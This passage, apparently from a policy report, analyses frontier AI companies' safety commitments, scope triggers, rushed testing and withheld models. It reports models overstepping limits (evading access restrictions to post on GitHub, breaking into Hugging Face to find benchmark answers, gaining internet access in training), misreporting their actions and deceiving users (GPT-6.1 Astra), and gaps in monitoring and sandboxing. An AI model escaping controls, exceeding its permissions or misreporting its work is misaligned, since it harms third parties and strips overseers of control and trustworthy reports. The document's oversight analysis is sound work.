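Version 3.0 reduces the first incentive without removing it. Anthropic still has to delay in some cases if it declares a model "highly capable", and it may have to let outsiders review its Risk Report. Anthropic also still decides for itself whether a model has reached that threshold.

The case against pausing unilaterally is also weaker for releases than for training. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could continue training as long as it met the security standard, even if its safeguards against misuse weren't ready for customers. Holding back a release would reduce its revenue, and eventually the research it funds, but would not stop that research immediately. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise about releases while making its promise about training depend on competitors.

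Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably, because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy.

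If they were right, the rewrite changed Anthropic's likely behaviour less than its critics fear and did more harm to the credibility of its next promise. Anthropic's recent training delay shows that it will sometimes stop without being obliged to. But a voluntary delay whose length the company chooses is a much smaller burden than an open-ended pause until safeguards are adequate. The critics also have a point about other companies. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their commitments as it did, without adopting its Risk Reports.

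### Telling a correction from a retreat

Companies need to correct their policies, so a revision isn't evidence of bad faith by itself. Advance notice would make revisions easier to judge. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect, which left outsiders no time to object. A month's notice would have let them ask whether any model close to release would have failed the old rules. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum period, so the new wording, which allows same-day publication, is only slightly weaker.

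Published reasons help too, provided they address the most important change. Anthropic's announcement is unusually frank about what went wrong with the old policy, but it does not contain the word "pause". In a separate post quoted by GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause "the biggest change" in that version.

Anthropic could also have made the versions easier to compare. It promises to record the differences in a changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement. Its policy history includes marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0, although 3.0 was a complete rewrite. A reader would have had to compare the two full documents to see that the rule on advance notice had changed.

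Outside review is the least developed of these checks. Anthropic pays a third party to examine its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the board approved a change without asking whether the change made anyone less safe. Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require one. Since April the trust has been able to request a review at other times. This is an improvement, but it applies to the reports and not to changes in the policy.

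A company could apply the old rules to any model it had already started testing and the new rules only to later models. This would remove much of the remaining suspicion that it had changed a rule to get a particular model released. Anthropic's rules on policy changes include no such provision.

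## Which models and uses trigger an assessment

Every promise to assess models takes effect at some event, such as a major public launch or the completion of a model that outperforms an earlier one. Until then, the promise doesn't require an assessment, however dangerous the model may be. A promise can therefore stay unchanged for years and still not apply to the model a company is about to release.

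### The White House scope clauses

Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* reproduces the July 2023 text of the White House commitments, in which promises about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text includes GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan in that frontier. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

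Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some overall measure of ability, and a hypothetical company's best model scores 70. The company then makes four launches, in this order, while its competitors release nothing new.

| Launch | Score | In scope, July wording | In scope, September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship | 85 | No | Yes |
| Cheaper version of the flagship | 80 | No | No |
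| Biology specialist, weak at most other tasks | 40 | No | No |
| Next flagship | 105 | Yes | Yes |

A company's first flagship model is the most capable it has ever handled, yet the company could skip red teaming it without breaking the July commitments. Three days after the announcement, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, and seemingly left out narrow-purpose systems too.

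The September wording covers the flagship but not the next two launches. If a model can seriously help an attacker once it scores 75, the cheaper version is also dangerous, and its refusals may be weaker if the company trained it differently. The specialist biology model could be the most dangerous of the four, but its overall score puts it out of scope.

Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* singles out the focus on frontier models as notable, and there is a reasonable case for it. New dangers are most likely to appear in models that can do something no earlier model could. If an attacker can already use a model that scores 100 on a capability test, one that scores 85 may add little risk. But the leading model's safeguards may make it refuse to help the attacker while the weaker one agrees, so comparing their abilities doesn't settle which adds more risk.

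The word "current" is also ambiguous. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the July clause to cover "the next generation" of models, meaning those more powerful than anything then on the market. If the threshold stays at its July 2023 level, almost every large model released today exceeds it. If it rises each time a more powerful model is released, only models that surpass all earlier ones need an assessment, and a company that stays in second place might never have to do one.

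The September wording has a different gap because it compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whether or not that model was released. Under a literal reading, a company that keeps a model scoring 110 for its own staff could release one scoring 105 without triggering the commitment. Few people would defend that reading, but companies now keep some of their strongest models in-house. It is also unclear whether the September wording replaced the original for the seven companies that had already signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

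### Updates and previews

A model within scope still has to meet the other conditions. The red-teaming promise covers "major public releases of new models", so the company decides what counts as major, public and new.

OpenAI usually treats an update as an addition to an earlier assessment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the two models as the next iteration of GPT-5, with largely the same safety measures. An addendum can still contain a good deal of new testing. The one for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), includes tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), health advice and deception, and of whether the model leaves a planted weakness alone when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem.

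Updates are risky because small changes add up. If each of ten updates makes a model 3% more capable, the last version is 34% more capable than the first, even though no single update looked significant. A company can catch this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed instead of the version it is replacing. Running full tests at a fixed interval, like the six months Anthropic adopted in 2024, also helps detect gradual change.

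Labels such as "preview" and "experimental" make it unclear what counts as a public release. A real preview, in which a few users get short, supervised access that the company can withdraw, is a sensible way to find problems. But Google also used "experimental" for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that ordinary users could try. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack gets the same answers whatever the label, so the number of people with access and how closely the company monitors them would be a better trigger for an assessment.

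Restricted releases are harder to classify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos publicly and offered it only to approved organisations. Restricting access is a safeguard, and probably a strong one. But if only a public release triggers an assessment, restricting access also removes the duty to test, even though the company restricted the model because it was unusually capable.

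### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions to developers without publishing a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own card.

Whether that was right depends on which models GPT-4.1 is compared with. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that the new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and could take in about a million tokens (fragments of text) at once. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* puts the gain over GPT-4o at 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. GPT-4.1 was therefore better than some well-known OpenAI models at coding, one of the skills most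 relevant to cyberattacks.

In the same week, though, OpenAI released two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before answering. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed both and found that neither reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If o3 fell short of High, GPT-4.1 probably did too. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI added that it "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", as quoted in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

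The comparison with o3 is a decent argument about dangerous capabilities but a weaker one about safeguards. OpenAI said reasoning helped o3 apply safety policies to suspicious requests, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason in that way. Tests of o3's refusals therefore revealed little about GPT-4.1's. A short report on GPT-4.1's refusals and resistance to jailbreaks would have supplied this information and taken little work.

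OpenAI probably did not break any White House promise under either scope clause, because its o1 model, released the previous December, was arguably stronger overall. The missing card shows how much depends on a word that OpenAI interprets for itself, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests.

A threshold such as High only takes effect once someone has measured the model. If staff decide in advance that a model is too weak to need testing, they won't find any evidence that they were wrong. A company could mostly solve this by running a quick set of tests on every release, and a full assessment whenever the results are surprising.

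Some rules instead base the trigger on the computing power used in training. OpenAI ties its Frontier Governance Framework, but not its Preparedness Framework, to legal compute thresholds. Before any testing, a company knows roughly how much computing power it has used, so there is less to argue about. But the measure is crude, because a small model can gain abilities from a larger one that helped train it.

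### Models that only employees use

Release-based triggers don't cover a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI's framework goes somewhat further by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold.

The requirements also vary with the type of danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that a High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse only when the model is deployed outside the company. That makes some sense, because a company has fewer employees than customers and knows who its employees are. The post also says that only a High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is harder to defend for internal use, since a misaligned model could cause harm even if every employee is trustworthy.

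In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that were running inside the company.

The first concerned a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

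OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations at the time had not captured this behaviour, and OpenAI does not list which of them it ran on this model before employees got access. After the failures, it paused access, built new tests based on them, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI reran a small set of the problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

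This is a good example of a company finding a problem and acting on it, although OpenAI is the only source for how well the repairs worked. OpenAI was slower to tell the public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* calculates that OpenAI did so at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

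The second incident did more harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a difficult set of problems called ExploitGym. Between 11 and 13 July, models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a promise to assess models before release would not have applied to it.

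In that account and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company set out which controls it was using.

| Control | In use during the tests? |
|---|---|
| Isolated test environment without direct internet access | Yes; OpenAI had tested it beforehand |
| Filters that stop customers' models from hacking | No; OpenAI left them off to measure full ability |
| The instructions and software that surround a model in products | No |
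| Automatic review of the model's actions | No |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | No |

OpenAI had a good reason to leave the filters off, since refusals can hide what a model can do. That reason doesn't apply to the monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts the security team doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI was already using such monitors on much of its other internal work.

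OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting these behaviours. In a test it also built after the incident, OpenAI found that the product version of the instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

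In late May, before the break-in, an internal team saw a model reach the internet when it should not have, and saw signs that models were leaving messages for each other. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these findings were, and the hacking tests resumed. A rule that any escape requires a new assessment before testing continues might have prevented the break-in.

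Since then OpenAI has required monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Other companies have similar gaps. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during tests while running without the monitoring used on public versions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, and that other developers' silence doesn't mean they had none.

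### Whether to assess a model before employees use it

The incidents strengthen the argument for assessing a model before internal use, which most of the experts who answered that question in 2023 already supported. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. A company can accept risks to itself, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

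Transformer describes other ways an internal model could cause harm. An employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or someone could steal it. A model that writes research code could also skew experiments or weaken the oversight of its successors. This last danger is the most speculative, but an assessment on release day would seem especially late for it, because the damage might already be in the next model. State laws so far require companies to do little more than describe how they handle internal risks.

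Companies can fairly reply that nobody can test a model without running it. A rule against running any model before assessing it would therefore be impossible to follow. OpenAI adds that limited use finds problems that tests miss, and the GitHub incident supports this.

But this only justifies running the model under tight restrictions, not giving it to hundreds of employees for ordinary work. A company can also assess the conditions of a test before it knows what the model can do. It could assume that the new model is clearly better than the last one, then ask what the model could reach if it misbehaved, who would notice and who could stop it. For the ExploitGym tests, asking who would notice would have revealed that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning.

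OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and it was training its frontier models without live internet access.

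These changes have not removed the risk. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September despite the new isolation, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's new rules require a safety review when a model moves from research to internal deployment, which begins when employees use it for practical work. But the research stage includes using models in isolated environments, and a model that solves open problems for the company's mathematicians could arguably belong to either stage. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack would have counted as research, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late. During the research stage, protection has to come from the training documentation and the monitoring.

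A company can decide not to release a model without deciding how its employees may use it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro reported that OpenAI would not say whether it planned to keep testing the model internally.

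## Testing under a launch deadline and the power to stop a launch

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff found the model's problems before the planned launch. A company that tests for only a few days is less likely to find such problems and may not have time to fix those it finds.

### What a company loses by testing faster

A company with one week to assess a model has to decide what to skip. It can run automated question sets in hours, so it will probably keep those. Outside red teaming and trials with human novices are harder to fit in, although they often reveal more about how much the model would help a real attacker.

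A launch deadline can also weaken elicitation by limiting how many setups testers try. Suppose M has a dangerous ability that shows up in only one in fifty of the prompts and tool setups they might try. Testers who try ten at random have an 18% chance of finding it, while testers who try a hundred have an 87% chance. Both groups could honestly report that they found nothing, but the first group's report would be much weaker evidence that M lacks the ability.

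Some elicitation requires fine-tuning, in which testers train a model on extra examples, such as worked problems in virology, to see how far a determined misuser could develop its abilities. This takes custom data and outside experts, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes, so it is easy to drop from a short schedule.

A rushed company may also have to test a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that is still in training. Later training can add abilities or weaken refusals. The difference between the checkpoint and the final version is often trivial, but the company can't know that without repeating at least some of the tests on the final version.

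Less time for testing also means fewer chances to respond to a bad result. Before GPT-4's release, Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how an attacker might use it against military computer systems. She told the Financial Times (2023) that she hadn't expected "quite such a detailed how-to". She and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the testing period.

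Improvement like that usually takes several rounds. If a round takes five days of testing and ten days of retraining (invented numbers), a company with six months can complete about twelve rounds. With only one week, it could finish the first tests but wouldn't have time to retrain the model to fix any problems.

The number of days is still a crude measure of testing, because thirty people can do as much in a week as one person can in thirty weeks, and software can run many tests at once. But extra testers can't make retraining faster, and developers can't start fixing a problem until someone has found it.

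### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board", whose job was to review new models for major risks before their public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that the board had not approved the test. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

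Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Earlier reports don't settle the matter. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met the chatbot months before its strange conversations made news in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Microsoft's statement fits Shaw's denial but doesn't establish which model the feature used two years later.

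Later accounts mostly support Kokotajlo, and Microsoft probably did test GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal reported that it did. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same account, but it summarises a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, who works for the Journal, so the two may rest on the same sources. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, also described the incident under oath in 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She may have heard about it from colleagues, but she had no obvious reason to invent it.

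*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The incident also exposed a gap that better testing would not have closed. Microsoft had its own access to the model, so the release could have gone ahead even if OpenAI's staff had followed the review process perfectly.

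### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Later in 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

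Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected the model to pass, so many were upset about how the company treated the tests rather than because they thought it had ignored a danger.

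A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the evaluations took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch date. It also had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners". She said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

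Both sides agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was adequate. One way to judge is by what OpenAI planned to do if the results were bad. In April, the preparedness representative had agreed with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

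The plan to release an earlier version if the tests found a problem counts in OpenAI's favour, because the tests could have changed which model customers received. But the plan also protected the launch date, and it would have worked only if the earlier version didn't have the same problem. The final review looks weaker. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. Advisers with limited time can catch an obvious failure, but they have little chance to question a borderline result or ask for another test.

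OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" the representative recalled.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covered the report on 11 April. OpenAI launched its o3 model the following week.

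TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that in some cases they had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless". Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

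The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline in testing. OpenAI was still training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests during those six months, so it spent some of that time on development. By 2025 it had also automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The more serious criticism is that OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to test for misuse. It had committed to customised tests of this kind, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether it could help develop a biological weapon. Outsiders can partly check the claim without relying on an anonymous source. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small model it released in early 2025, says that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but The Decoder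 found no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't explain why the company would stop doing something it had said it would do.

A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. It may well be right, but it was asking outsiders to accept its judgement of how much a model had changed.

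When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which is a general policy and doesn't show how long the company tested a particular model. OpenAI could have answered by publishing how many days each group of testers had with the final version of o3.

None of this shows that OpenAI released a dangerous model, and nobody quoted in these reports disputed the Safety Advisory Group's finding that o3 was below the High threshold. But if the testers were right about the schedule, that finding deserved less confidence than it would have after months of testing.

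### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the group can't block a launch. It can still have a lot of influence, because a chief executive who overrules a clear warning takes a large personal risk. But testers who have only a week are less likely to produce a clear warning.

Outsiders may not know who gives the advice either. In April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete, an OpenAI spokesperson said that an employee named Agarwal had led the group for two months and was making "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards models needed. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and said they "could never really tell what we had promised". Employees who don't know what the company has promised can't easily object if it breaks a promise.

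A board of directors has more formal power than any safety team, since it can dismiss the chief executive, but it still needs to know what is happening to use that power. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central writes that an independent director learned of the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting, which Altman had attended.

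These accounts come largely from people on one side of a bitter dispute. The directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 had reason to remember his conduct unfavourably, and they gave several reasons for the vote that were unrelated to launches. One of them, Natasha McCauley, said in testimony for Musk's lawsuit that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Even dismissal, the board's greatest power, kept Altman out for only a matter of days, and McCauley left the board.

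Piedmont Exedra reports that in the same trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his answer is not evidence that it was. His reasoning seems right, however, because a board that judged skipped reviews by their outcomes would object only after a disaster.

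Giving safety staff a veto would address some of these problems. The main argument against it is that they might be too cautious, since they would be blamed for a disaster but lose little from a needless delay. As a compromise, a company could let its head of safety postpone any launch by a few weeks, after which the chief executive could overrule them in writing. The company would keep control of its products, but nobody could use a launch party or a competitor's announcement as a reason to skip a test.

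OpenAI already gives its staff a power like this over training, since it expects them to pause work after a severe alert that they can't rule out. The pause isn't always immediate. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the September incident, in which a model in training got round its internet restrictions, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run ended about two and a half hours later. That is still much quicker than a decision that has to go through a company's leaders.

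### Models that companies held back or restricted in 2026

Before that summer's security incidents, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations because of the model's unusual capabilities. Its other Claude models stayed on sale. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to everyone else, at least for a time, but approved organisations could still pay for access and report problems, so a restricted release costs much less than a cancelled one.

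On 7 August, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Mint, OpenAI later said that with the right tools and access, the model could find new security vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI launched the model in early September, about four weeks after the finding. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

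Securing Astra mainly delayed research. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Many Astra projects had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, so not all of the delay came from assessing one model. It is unclear how much the measures delayed Astra's launch.

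OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

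In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported its actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. For example, if a user asked such a model to repair a program, it might also change the settings of a connected account and then mention only the repair.

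Jain described a trade-off in reducing what the industry calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up or take shortcuts when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A model that keeps going past obstacles gets more work done, but some obstacles are there because the user doesn't want it to go further. OpenAI may therefore have withheld the model for a reason closely tied to the improvement that would have helped sell it.

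OpenAI had other products to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI also documented GPT-6.1 Terra, from the same generation as the cancelled model, in October. The company doesn't appear to have estimated what the cancellation cost. It lost an improvement to a flagship that was less than a month old, probably a small loss compared with having no new flagship at all.

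Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but couldn't check it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when tests fell short. He said OpenAI had not publicly defined the failed criteria, and he asked for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

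OpenAI has also not explained how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the model it was already selling. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and did it anyway.

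The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation, so the figures don't predict how often customers would see such behaviour. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had some of the same faults as GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it later cancelled. Mother Jones reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about the steps it had taken. Without scores for both models, outsiders can't tell whether the newer one was much worse or OpenAI had raised its standard.

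Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said the company delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so it also supported his argument that companies can be trusted to decide for themselves. "Safety and security concerns" could mean a serious test failure or a few weeks of routine repairs.

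### Comparing the rushed launches with the withheld ones

| Case | Bad result before release | What else the company could offer | Public incidents and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None reported | Ordinary Bing search | Little |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | None reported | Earlier version, GPT-4 | White House promise |
| o3, 2025 | None above the High threshold | o1, o3-mini | Voluntary commitments |
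| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unusually strong capabilities | Other Claude models | Before the summer's incidents |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Critical cyber capability | Older GPT models | Hugging Face attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeded its permissions, misreported its actions | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Several incidents, legal action |
| Muse, 2026 | Unspecified concerns | Earlier Muse models | Calls for an industry slowdown |

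The clearest difference is that the companies that held back or restricted a model say they had found something wrong or dangerous. In the earlier cases, nobody has reported that the company ignored a bad result. This suggests that companies may respond reasonably well to clear failures but do too little to look for them. If so, a rule about how long and how thoroughly to test would help more than a rule about what to do when a model fails.

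An innocent explanation for the same pattern is that the models of 2022 to 2025 were less capable, so longer testing might also have found nothing that justified a delay. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and they may have been right.

Having another model to sell makes a delay less expensive but doesn't make a company want one, so it only partly explains why a company stops a launch. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also had an older model to sell, and even a tested version ready to launch, when it rushed GPT-4o.

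Outside pressure was stronger in late 2026. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it was apologising to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company developing new models without further safeguards. Another model that often exceeded its permissions would have been unusually embarrassing that week. In at least one case, the federal government also pressed for caution, asking OpenAI to stagger a release over security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Mythos Preview is the main counterexample, since Anthropic restricted it before any of the summer's break-ins had become public.

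It may also matter who would be harmed. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so the company had a commercial reason to withhold the model. The tests OpenAI shortened in 2024 and 2025 were partly meant to detect help with biological weapons, whose victims would mostly not be customers. We would expect this pattern if companies mainly guard against harms they would have to pay for. GPT-6 Astra fits that explanation less well, because OpenAI restricted hacking abilities that could be used against anyone.

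Seven cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. All the rushed or unapproved releases in the table happened before 2026 and all the withheld or restricted ones in 2026, so anything that changed in between would appear to explain the difference, and capabilities, public incidents and political pressure all increased together. Four of the seven cases are OpenAI's decisions about its own models, and a fifth concerns its partner's use of one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

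Most of what outsiders know about rushed testing came from employees who risked their jobs or shares by talking, while the companies announced or confirmed the delays themselves. The table therefore omits any rushed launch that nobody leaked and any model that a company quietly dropped after a bad test. To learn what makes a company wait, researchers would need a record of every launch decision over several years, including the date of the final tests, their results, and who approved the release.

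## Publishing results and giving outside testers access

Outsiders can learn about a company's assessment of a model from the company's own report or from outside testers. If the company publishes no report and gives outside testers no access, nobody else can tell whether it skipped the assessment, did it badly, or did it well and kept the results private.

Anyone can read a company's published report, but readers have to trust the company's account of its own work. An outside tester can check directly whether a model refuses to help with a pathogen, but will probably have time to test for only a few kinds of risk and may have agreed to keep the results secret.

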